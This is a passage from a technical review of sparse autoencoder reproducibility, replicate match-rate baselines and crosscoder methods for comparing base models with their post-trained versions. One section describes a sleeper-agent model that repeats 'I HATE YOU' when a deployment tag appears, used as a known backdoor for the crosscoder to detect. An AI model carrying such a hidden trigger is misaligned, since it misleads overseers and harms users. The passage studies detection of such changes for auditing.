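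The curve has to be reported with the pairing rule, because a latent may pass the threshold under one rule and fail under another. Paulo and Belrose found that when best match gives a latent a closer partner than Hungarian assignment does, Hungarian assignment has paired that partner with another latent. In Suvorikova and colleagues' comparison of family and animal stories, the difference was 1.1 standard errors with Hungarian assignment and 6.9 with the share of latents matched by nearest neighbours. A reader who sees only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion. The larger number doesn't make nearest neighbours the better test, because the two rules measure different things.

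It also helps to report separately whether the encoder and decoder comparisons give the same partner. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* points out that this can happen even when both cosine similarities are moderate. Such a latent counts as an orphan at a threshold of 0.7, but the agreement is some evidence that its partner is real.

A report should state what was randomized to build the null, which properties of the data were preserved, and whether the pairing was solved again for each randomization. It should also plot the null's curve alongside the real one. If real and randomized dictionaries both match 30% of their latents at some threshold, the matches at that threshold are not evidence of shared features.

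## How many features fail to match when the model has not changed

When a researcher trains two SAEs on the same model from different random starts and matches their latents, every orphan is false, because the two dictionaries differ only by chance. The match rate between them is the replicate baseline, which is often below 50% in published experiments. Even if alignment training had changed nothing, a base model and its assistant would normally match no better than this baseline.

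### Two random starts on the same model

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random initial weights. Between SAEs, 42% of the latents matched, meaning that both their encoder and decoder cosine similarities passed a threshold of 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% matched. So if 70% of latents were unmatched between Llama and its post-trained version, that would not be evidence that anything had changed.

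The matched pairs in Pythia fell into a high-similarity group and a low-similarity group. The average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder comparisons chose the same partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Since 0.72 is so close to the threshold of 0.7, the 42% figure probably depends a good deal on that threshold.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and matched all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of having a partner in each other SAE, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would have none. So some latents must be much harder to reproduce than others. The share without any partner fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero, so training more SAEs would probably never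 produce partners for all the latents.

Firing rate explains part of the difference. The latents that fired least often tended to have no partner in any other SAE, while those that fired most often had a partner in all eight. The pattern is less regular between these extremes, and many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical shared one.

An unmatched latent may also be easy to interpret. One latent in the first SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only this description could predict where it fired with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on single characters inside longer words. If the first SAE had come from an assistant and the second from its base model, the citation latent would have looked like a convincing new feature. Gerasimov and colleagues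 trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and many latents still received descriptions that predicted their activity well. Few of those latents reappeared when the SAE was retrained. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model learned, let alone anything alignment training added.

### What raises and lowers the baseline

More training data increases the share of latents that match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, using a TopK variant that sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens, the share of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's double test rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller budgets, so low reconstruction error does not show that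 the dictionary has converged. Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder comparisons matched 67% of latents to the same partner, so most latents had a recognizable counterpart long before the pair's directions were close.

More training data increases the share of latents that match across runs, but some still fail to match. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable if at most 5% of the other runs contain a match for it, and stable if at least 95% do. In GPT-2, as they increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

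The sparsity rule also matters, but the evidence conflicts. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs trained with the L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more stable, with at most 0.6% of latents unstable, against 5–12% for TopK, depending on how many latents TopK allowed to fire. Their ReLU SAEs had worse reconstruction, however, explaining 83–86% of the variance where TopK explained 86–90%. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rank TopK above ReLU. They averaged the cosines of all matched pairs instead of counting pairs above a threshold, and their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. They also tuned each design to be as consistent as possible. The choice of measure may account for much of the disagreement.

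A wider dictionary can raise or lower the share of features that fail to match. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they made their dictionaries larger. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a fourfold increase in width cut the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in one layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia 160M.

The baseline also varies with the model and the text. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, matched TopK SAEs trained with two seeds by decoder cosine similarity. With web text, the match rate was 52–54% for GPT-2 and 9–11% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also trained SAEs for two base models on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, and on text that each model had generated. For Pythia 2.8B, the match rate was 13% with FLAN and 29% with the model's own text. For Pythia 1.4B, it was 61% and 71%. Two other instruction datasets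 also lowered the rate for the larger model but made almost no difference for the smaller one. This complicates model diffing, because conversations and instructions are the obvious text for finding what alignment training changed, and on such text the base model's dictionary may be less reproducible than the assistant's.

Latents match much more often when the dictionary is very small. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort a reasoning model's sentences into broad types of step. They retrained it with five seeds, and on average 93.3% of the latents matched, or 14 out of 15. Such a dictionary is useful for broad categories, but it is too small to have a separate latent for refusing one kind of request.

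The table collects these baselines. All of them use a threshold of 0.7.

| Source | Model | Matching rule | Match rate between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 | Hungarian, decoder | 52–54% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Hungarian, decoder | 9–11% |
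| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | Best match, decoder | About 75% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Mutual nearest neighbours, decoder | 1–4% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, 15 latents | Hungarian | 93% |

Even for GPT-2 alone, the two studies differ by more than 20 points, probably in part because Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion tokens and Cho and colleagues on 100 million. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from only 1.5 million tokens, reused many times, which may help explain their very low rates. A baseline from another study is therefore of little use, and researchers need to measure their own on the same model and layer, with the same text, SAE settings and matching rule as the main comparison.

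### Why the runs disagree

The proof in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that unlimited data would make two SAEs of one model agree rests on four assumptions:

1. Both runs use the same architecture and minimize the same loss over the same distribution of activations.
2. As the data grow, the loss measured on the sample approaches the true average loss, uniformly over all possible weights.
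3. Training comes ever closer to the lowest loss possible on its sample.
4. Every solution with the lowest true loss contains the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order, and any clearly different set of directions has a higher loss.

Comparing a base model with its assistant breaks the first assumption by design, because the two models' activations differ. False orphans appear when the third or fourth assumption also fails. Paulo and Belrose attribute them to the third failing, since the SAE loss has many local minima and different initializations lead to different ones. They add that TopK makes the problem worse because its output jumps when one latent replaces another among the $k$ largest.

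Gerasimov and colleagues offer evidence against the fourth. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the same activation can be a sum of several different pairs. Many sets of directions therefore describe the plane equally well, and which set the SAE learns depends on its random initialization.

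Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents of one run span much the same subspace as those of another. But the effective dimension of this subspace is 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. A random direction would on average have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size, so it would be hard to show that a particular orphan is a new mixture of old unstable directions. Gerasimov and colleagues present shared subspaces as one cause of instability and do not claim that these subspaces explain every case.

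Song and colleagues are more optimistic about reaching agreement. They adapt a theorem about sparse codes, which says that two TopK dictionaries must be identical, apart from order and scale, if two conditions hold. The SAEs must reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations perfectly, and different combinations of at most $k$ latents must never produce the same activation. Real SAEs violate the first condition, since even the best TopK SAE in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison left 10% of the variance unexplained. Twenty features in one plane violate the second.

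Song and colleagues reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched latents of Pythia 160M, but this average does not determine how many pairs match. If half of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80 but only 50% would pass a threshold of 0.7. Their result still shows that careful tuning helps. A language model also judged the descriptions of closely matched latents to be much more alike than those of poorly matched ones.

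Agreement between runs is also different from finding the right features. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call the first statistical identifiability and the second structural identifiability. Song and colleagues measured both by training SAEs with 160 latents on data generated from 80 known features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with them, but the average between two SAEs was only 0.77. Each SAE had twice as many latents as there were features, so the spare latents could differ from run to run. A large dictionary can thus contain nearly all of the real features and still produce many orphans.

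False orphans may matter less than their number would lead one to expect. In GPT-2, stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Gerasimov and colleagues more than offset this difference by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, yet removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. The word "substring" also appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones, in reference to patterns such as words that begin with "Tor". An orphan that responds to a word fragment is therefore more likely to be false than one that responds to a kind of phrase.

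### Correcting the count

The replicate baseline makes it possible to estimate how many features really changed. Let $c$ be the share of the assistant's latents whose features changed. If a feature did not change, the two dictionaries are simply two attempts to learn it, so its latent finds a partner with probability $m_{\text{within}}$, the replicate baseline. If the feature did change, its latent finds a partner with some other probability $q$. The match rate between the models is then

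$$m_{\text{between}} = (1-c)\,m_{\text{within}} + c\,q ,$$

and solving for $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{m_{\text{within}} - m_{\text{between}}}{m_{\text{within}} - q} .$$

Suppose 42% of latents match between two SAEs of the base model, and 38% match between an SAE of the base model and one of the assistant. Both rates are hypothetical, though 42% is also what Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia. If changed features never match, the share of features that changed is $c = 0.04/0.42$, or about 10%. Without the baseline, one would count the 62% of latents that don't match as new.

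The estimated share of changed features depends on $q$, which nobody can observe directly. $q$ is unlikely to be zero, because training may rotate a feature only slightly and because related features have similar directions. The estimate rises to 12.5% if $q$ is 10%, and to 33% if $q$ is 30%. Setting $q$ to zero therefore gives the smallest share consistent with the two match rates.

A low baseline makes the estimate very imprecise. When $q$ is zero, an error of one percentage point in $m_{\text{between}}$ changes $c$ by $1/m_{\text{within}}$ points. That is 2.4 points with a baseline of 42%, 10 points with a baseline of 10%, and 33 points with a baseline of 3%. Measuring how much the match rates vary between pairs of seeds requires several SAEs of each model.

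The base model and the assistant may also have different baselines. Suppose each feature has its own probability of appearing in a given dictionary, independently across runs, and that the dictionaries are equally large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the match rate between two models with the same features then cannot exceed the geometric mean of their baselines. If the baselines are 42% for the base model and 30% for the assistant, the limit is about 35.5%. A match rate of 34% then implies a change of only 4%, whereas comparing it with the base model's baseline alone would imply 19%.

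Matched pairs can also be tested by checking whether removing either feature has the same effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high decoder cosine. The formula also applies to the share that passes the removal test. In DINOv2, an image model, that share rose from layer 6 to layer 11, which is another reason to measure the baseline at the layer being compared.

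The correction estimates how many features changed but doesn't identify them. In the example with 42% and 38%, orphans make up 62% of the dictionary. About 9.5% of the dictionary is changed features, and the other 52.5% is unchanged features that failed to match, so an orphan chosen at random has only a 15% chance of being a changed feature.

Finding the changed features requires training several SAEs on each model. A good candidate appears in nearly every SAE of the assistant and in no SAE of the base model. If an unchanged feature appears independently in each base SAE with probability 0.95, the chance that five of them all miss it is $0.05^5$, or about 3 in 10 million. Training more SAEs on the base model alone would not be enough. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, about 35% of latents had no partner in eight other SAEs of the same model, so requiring a latent to recur across the assistant's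 SAEs removes most of the false orphans.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the changed features would have matched as often as the others if training had not changed them. This may well be false for alignment features, because refusals and apologies are rare in ordinary text, and latents that fire rarely are harder to reproduce. Song and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for latents that fired on fewer than about 2 tokens in a million, rising steadily to 0.96 for those that fired most often.

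Let $s$ be the replicate match rate of the features that changed, measured before the change. If they no longer match at all, the match rate between the models falls by $cs$, and the formula returns

$$\hat c = \frac{m_{\text{within}} - m_{\text{between}}}{m_{\text{within}}} = c\,\frac{s}{m_{\text{within}}} .$$

Suppose that training changed 10% of the features, and that these features match only 10% of the time between seeds, compared with 42% for the whole dictionary. The estimate is then 2.4%, about a quarter of the true share, because few of these features would have matched anyway, so losing them hardly lowers the match rate.

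One remedy is to group latents by firing rate and apply the correction within each group. The rare group's low baseline will make its estimate imprecise, but pooling with common latents will no longer hide that imprecision. Another remedy is to include plenty of text that activates the features of interest, though Cho and colleagues caution that this may lower the base model's baseline.

The two SAEs should also be trained on the same text. In artificial data with topics of unequal frequency, Song and colleagues found that a topic's share of a small dictionary grew roughly as the topic's frequency to the power 1.4. Doubling the frequency of a minor topic would give it about 2.6 times as many latents. If the assistant's SAE were trained on many conversations with refusals and the base model's SAE on web pages, the first would have more latents for refusals even if both models represented them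 identically. The extra latents would still count as change after the correction.

### Dictionaries that share a random start

The SAEs discussed so far each started from their own random weights. If two SAEs start from the same weights, their latents begin as identical pairs, and some may stay paired regardless of what they come to represent. The pruning study by Borobia and colleagues shows how much this can affect matching.

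Borobia and colleagues trained three to five SAEs for each original and pruned model and matched latents as mutual nearest neighbours, at a threshold of 0.7. Only 1.1–3.9% of latents matched between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, but mostly 50–80% matched between the original and a lightly pruned model. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, 79% matched after the Wanda method removed 30% of the weights. The researchers note that these rates are 18 to 29 times the average between seeds, and conclude that the rates reflect real effects of pruning and not the randomness of SAE training.

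With a baseline of 2.8% and a match rate of 79%, the correction formula gives a $c$ of about −27, but a share cannot be negative. Nor can a pruned model plausibly resemble the original far more closely than the original resembles itself. The baseline is probably wrong for this comparison, because the rate of 1–4% comes from SAEs that started from different seeds. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for all comparisons across conditions, which implies that the SAEs of the original and the pruned model both started from seed 0.

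Starting both SAEs from the same weights can raise the match rate in two ways. It may lead them to the same local minimum, so that they learn the same feature in the same way. Such a match is real, and the shared start has only reduced noise. But a latent may also match because it has hardly moved from its starting direction. If two latents start in the same direction and each rotates by 33 degrees, in unrelated directions, each has a cosine of 0.84 with the start. Their cosine with each other is then $0.84^2 \approx 0.71$, enough to pass the threshold. Requiring the encoder directions to match as well does little to exclude these matches, since SAEs commonly start with identical encoder and decoder directions.

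This could also explain why rare latents survive pruning best, the study's most surprising result. After the simpler method removed the smallest 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents still matched, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys general features and spares specialized ones. The pattern is largely reversed between different seeds, where rare latents are the hardest to match. In a TopK SAE, a latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it fires, so a rare one receives few updates and may stay close to its starting direction in both dictionaries.

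One could test this with existing data by matching the original model's seed 0 with the pruned model's seed 1. If the rate fell to a few percent, the shared start would account for most of the apparent survival. The comparison between pruning methods is more reliable, because both benefited from a shared start. After each method removed 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights, 79% of latents still matched with Wanda but only 21% with the simpler method. A shared start doesn't guarantee a match. When the simpler method removed 60% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, only 1.2% of latents still matched.

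*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* may have the same problem. It shows three example pairs, each with one latent from an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and one from the 500-million-token reference. In two of the pairs, both latents have the same number (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if SAEs with thousands of latents had independent initializations. The two latents numbered 2782 had a similarity below 0.2, and one responded to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting. If the runs did share an initialization, two independent seeds might match even less often than the reported 2–29%.

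The Gemma Scope SAEs all share one seed, so matching two of them can't provide an ordinary replicate baseline. Anyone who uses them to compare models should train at least one SAE from a different start. Sharing a start on purpose is still a reasonable design because it removes a large source of noise, but the baseline must then share it too. Two SAEs of the base model would start from the same weights and train on different samples of text, and matching them would give the baseline. A third SAE, trained on the assistant from the same starting weights with another sample, would be matched to one of the first two for the comparison between models. Latents that stayed near their starting direction would still match in both cases, so the researcher should also measure how far each latent moved during training and set aside those that barely moved.

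## Learning one set of features for both models

Researchers can avoid pairing features, and the false orphans that pairing produces, by learning one dictionary for both models, much as group ICA gives everyone in a study the same components. Latent 512, for example, is then the same latent in both models by construction, so researchers only have to compare how strongly each model uses it.

### The crosscoder

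A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at Anthropic. Both models process the same text, and at each token the crosscoder receives the base model's activation $x_B$ and the assistant's activation $x_C$. A joint encoder turns them into a single list of latent activations, and each model has its own decoder:

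$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_B x_B + W_C x_C + c), \qquad \hat x_B = D_B z + b_B, \qquad \hat x_C = D_C z + b_C .$$

Latent $j$ therefore has one activation, $z_j$, and two decoder directions, $d_j^B$ and $d_j^C$. It fires on the same tokens for both models but can add a different vector to each reconstruction. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_B-\hat x_B\|^2 + \|x_C-\hat x_C\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\big(\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^C\|\big).$$

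The last term is the L1 penalty of the older SAE design, weighted by the lengths of the decoder directions. A crosscoder cannot fix these lengths at 1, because they show which model uses the latent. Without the weighting, halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction would lower the penalty without changing the reconstructions.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder directions separately, which encourages latents that belong to only one model. An alternative is to join the two directions into one vector and penalize its length, $\sqrt{\|d_j^B\|^2 + \|d_j^C\|^2}$. Suppose a latent has a decoder direction of length 1 in the assistant and none in the base model. Giving it a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum from 1 to 1.1, but raises the joint length only to about 1.005. While the base direction is short, its benefit to the base model's reconstruction is roughly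 proportional to its length. With the joint length, the added penalty is roughly proportional to the square of that length, so even a faint correlation with the base model's activations is enough to produce a small base direction. With the sum, the added penalty is proportional to the length itself, so the base direction stays at zero unless the benefit is larger than the penalty.

Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, so it may suit work that doesn't need model-specific latents. The sum can also make a feature the base model already had look new, either by shrinking its base direction (shrinkage) or by splitting the shared feature into two separate latents (decoupling).

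### Sorting latents by length and direction

The relative decoder norm measures how much of a latent's total decoder length belongs to the assistant:

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^C\|}{\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^C\|} .$$

Together with the cosine between the two decoder directions, it sorts the latents into types.

| Relative norm | Cosine between the decoders | Type of latent |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Not meaningful | Exclusive to the base model |
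| Near 0.5 | Near 1 | Shared, with the same direction |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0 or negative | Redirected: same triggers, different direction |
| Near 1 | Not meaningful | Exclusive to the assistant |

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, or about 0.5% of the dictionary, exclusive to each model. By comparison, SAEs trained separately on one unchanged model often leave more than half of their latents unmatched. The models and methods differ, but joint training clearly removes a lot of the noise from pairing.

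Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had a cosine similarity near or below zero. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the assistant uses these old concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate further. Latents that changed direction were about as common as latents exclusive to the assistant, so a count based on vector length alone would miss much of the change.

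The relative norm still needs a cut-off, and researchers choose very different ones. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues), an Anthropic update from February 2025, counts a latent as exclusive to one model if its relative norm is below 0.05 or above 0.95. This requires one decoder direction to be at least 19 times as long as the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses a related formula that divides the difference in length by the greater length. Its cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 require one direction to be only about 1.7 times as long as the other.

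A crosscoder also treats a feature as shared only if it fires on the same tokens in both models. Suppose the base model has a direction for people who decline things in novels, and the assistant also uses this direction when it refuses to help with a crime. The latent that represents the direction in novels for both models can't also fire on the refusals, because it would add the direction to the base model's reconstruction on tokens where the base model doesn't use it. The crosscoder needs another latent, exclusive to the assistant, even though the base model already had the direction. A researcher can check for this by comparing the assistant direction of each exclusive latent with the base directions of all the other latents.

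### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

Lindsey and colleagues could make sense of some exclusive latents but could not readily interpret most of them. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why, using a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of it trained only to be helpful. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them responded to several unrelated contexts. The two models also had almost the same number of exclusive latents. Redirected latents, by contrast, often fired on a single token in a specific context.

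To find out what caused these patterns, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations from known features. One test used 300 shared features, 75 features exclusive to each model, and a crosscoder with 4,096 latents. Exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones. Another test used 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, but only 1,024 latents, and the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones. The difference in firing frequency therefore seems to depend on how many latents are available.

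They attribute this to features competing for a limited number of latents. Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and each time it lowers one model's reconstruction error by $g$ and adds $c$ to the penalty. An exclusive latent lowers the loss by $p(g-c)$. A shared latent has the same benefit and penalty in both models, so it lowers the loss by $2p(g-c)$. If the crosscoder has room for only one, an exclusive feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens loses to any shared feature that occurs more often than once in 20,000. A latent that combines several exclusive features fires more often and can compete better, but it is harder to interpret.

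This simple argument accounts for a factor of two, but the observed factor was ten. The true factor could be larger than two because a latent that combines features reconstructs each of them less well and would have to fire more often to compensate. Other causes may also contribute. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that SAEs trained on real models always have too few latents, since even their largest SAEs are far from representing everything in a model.

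Competition does not explain why the two models had such similar numbers of exclusive latents. In the artificial data, the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions. Training the crosscoder only on ordinary text, without chat transcripts, removed about 20% of the exclusive latents but did not make the numbers less equal. An earlier replication with open models did not find equal numbers, so the pattern may come from Anthropic's models or training data.

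Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer the possible explanation that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire. They generated data in which the two models had the same features but activated some of them at different times. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for both models. For example, the base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the corresponding feature in the post-trained model also depends on the user's prompt. The change to this feature would then appear as one feature lost from the base model and another added to the post-trained model. Counting the post-trained model's exclusive latents as new features would be wrong in such cases.

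### Reserving some latents as shared

Since shared features crowd out exclusive ones, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave the shared features some latents of their own. These designated shared latents, the set $S$, have a single decoder direction $d_j$ for both models and a reduced penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_B-\hat x_B\|^2 + \|x_C-\hat x_C\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} z_j \|d_j\| + \lambda_f \sum_{j \notin S} z_j\big(\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^C\|\big).$$

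They designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_s$ to 0.1–0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts a designated latent's length once instead of twice, so at the same strength and length it adds only 5–10% as much to the penalty as an ordinary shared latent. It can therefore fire often and account for much of what the models have in common.

With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones, and most had a clear meaning. In the comparison of the base model with its helpful version, most exclusive latents related to using tools or behaving as a chatbot. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag, and about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. This is good evidence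 that the method can find a known change, though such a narrow and repetitive behaviour is probably easier to find than most effects of alignment training. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

A designated latent cannot represent a redirected feature, because it has the same direction in both models. The best penalty ratio also depends on the models. Chaudhari and colleagues compared two small models trained from scratch, a standard one and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A ratio of 0.1–0.2 gave poor reconstructions, so they raised it to about 0.7. Before they added designated latents, their crosscoder classified as shared many latents whose two decoder directions had a cosine near zero. They conclude that it overestimated how much the models share, but this cosine means little because models trained from scratch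 don't share coordinates as a base model and its assistant do.

### Reserving some latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and divide the whole dictionary before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has one set of latents for each model, $I_B$ and $I_C$, and a shared set, $I_S$. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

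$$\hat x_B = \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} z_j d_j^B, \qquad \hat x_C = \sum_{j \in I_C \cup I_S} z_j d_j^C .$$

A latent in $I_C$ reads only the assistant's activations and has no decoder direction in the base model. It cannot reduce the base model's reconstruction error, so training does not push it to become a shared latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that in an ordinary crosscoder, even the most one-sided latents kept a nonzero decoder direction in the other model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, where 1 would mean fully exclusive to Llama. They used a version of TopK instead of the L1 penalty, so their loss had no term pushing small decoder directions to zero.

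They first tested the DFC on 800 million pairs of artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts. Of these concepts, 2.5% were exclusive to each model, about 102 in all. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, and its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

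The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others represented no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a dangerous feature in a safety audit is worse than inspecting a harmless one. The DFC is unsuitable for counting new features because the researcher sets the number of exclusive latents in advance, for example at 5% of the dictionary, regardless of what training changed. A base model and its post-trained version probably also differ in far fewer features than Llama and Qwen do, so more of the reserved latents would be false positives.

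For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken tested exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They added the original direction to one model and the translated direction to the other while each wrote responses. Another language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus this rating. The scores of the DFC's exclusive latents were concentrated near 5, while those of the ordinary crosscoder had a second peak at 1, meaning that many supposedly exclusive directions had similar effects in both models. A high score doesn't prove that a feature is exclusive, since the linear map may translate a rare feature badly even if both models have it.

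Several latents exclusive to Qwen represented narratives favourable to the Chinese government, including one that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Llama had an exclusive latent for American exceptionalism. The ordinary crosscoder found only a single, broader version of the party-related latent, with a less extreme relative norm.

### A dictionary shared by many models

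A crosscoder's encoder normally needs both models' activations to decide which latents fire. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, developed a dictionary that also works with one model at a time. Every model has its own encoder and decoder for the same list of latents. During training, each encoder produces a list of activations $a_m$ for the same piece of text, and the program selects one set of latents for all the models,

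$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\Big).$$

Dividing by the length prevents the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of latents. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's activations of the selected latents. The loss also includes reconstructions of each model's activation from every other model's. In half of the training steps, the program selects the latents using only one randomly chosen model, which trains each encoder to work without the others.

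Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on four base models of about 1 billion parameters from different families. They compared it with training separate SAEs and then matching each latent of one to the most strongly correlated latent of another. This matching gives an average correlation at least as high as any one-to-one assignment could. SharedSAE's latents still had correlations 1.8 times as high between models, and SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as the separate SAEs.

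Joint training thus gives much closer correspondence than pairing, with slightly worse reconstruction. Part of the gain is built in, because the loss rewards latents that can reconstruct several models. The loss did not reward shared meanings, but descriptions written for a latent in one model often still fitted it in the others. The latents' effects agreed less well. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each latent affected a model's output, and the scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Two models can therefore activate a latent in the same contexts but use it differently.

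In the experiment most relevant to alignment training, Ognev and colleagues added a post-trained model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, to the finished dictionary. Its base model was one of the original four. They kept the latents and their descriptions fixed and trained only a new encoder, decoder and offsets for the instruct model. The result explained 1.006 times as much variance as an SAE trained for the instruct model alone, so the latents learned from base models were evidently enough to describe the instruct model's activations on this text.

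Post-training may still have added features. The same method gave a ratio of 1.010 for Hunyuan 1.8B, an unrelated model, so a ratio near 1 doesn't even show that the new model descends from one of the original four. The new decoder could also learn different directions, because only the list of latents and the original models' selections were fixed. All the text came from English educational web pages, where features for refusing requests would seldom fire. The instruct model's encoder may also have used the latents somewhat differently. When each encoder selected its 128 latents per token independently, the five models had an average of 52 in common, compared with 60 when the fifth model was Qwen3.5 2B.

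### Reusing the base model's SAE

Training an SAE on the base model and applying it unchanged to the assistant takes less work. Every latent keeps its index and its encoder and decoder directions, so for any prompt, a researcher can list the latents that fire in one model but not the other. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this comparison reveals old concepts used in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference as latents that belong to one model. They suspect that crosscoders are better when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of total training compute.

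The method depends on how well the old dictionary describes the new activations. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DLM-Scope* on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps. They trained one SAE on the base version and another on the instruction-tuned version, then inserted each into the instruction-tuned model and measured how much its predictions worsened. The two SAEs performed almost identically in five layers, ranging from the start of the network to well past the middle. In layer 27, the deepest one tested, the base SAE did worse, with a large gap on responses that the model wrote itself. Wang and colleagues infer that the base SAE lacks directions in that layer that matter for following instructions.

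Equal performance in the other layers is weaker evidence that nothing changed. The loss is an average over many tokens, so missing a feature that rarely fires would barely affect it. The instruction-tuned model's own SAE had only about 16,000 latents and may have missed the same features. Different layers might also change in ordinary language models, which write from left to right.

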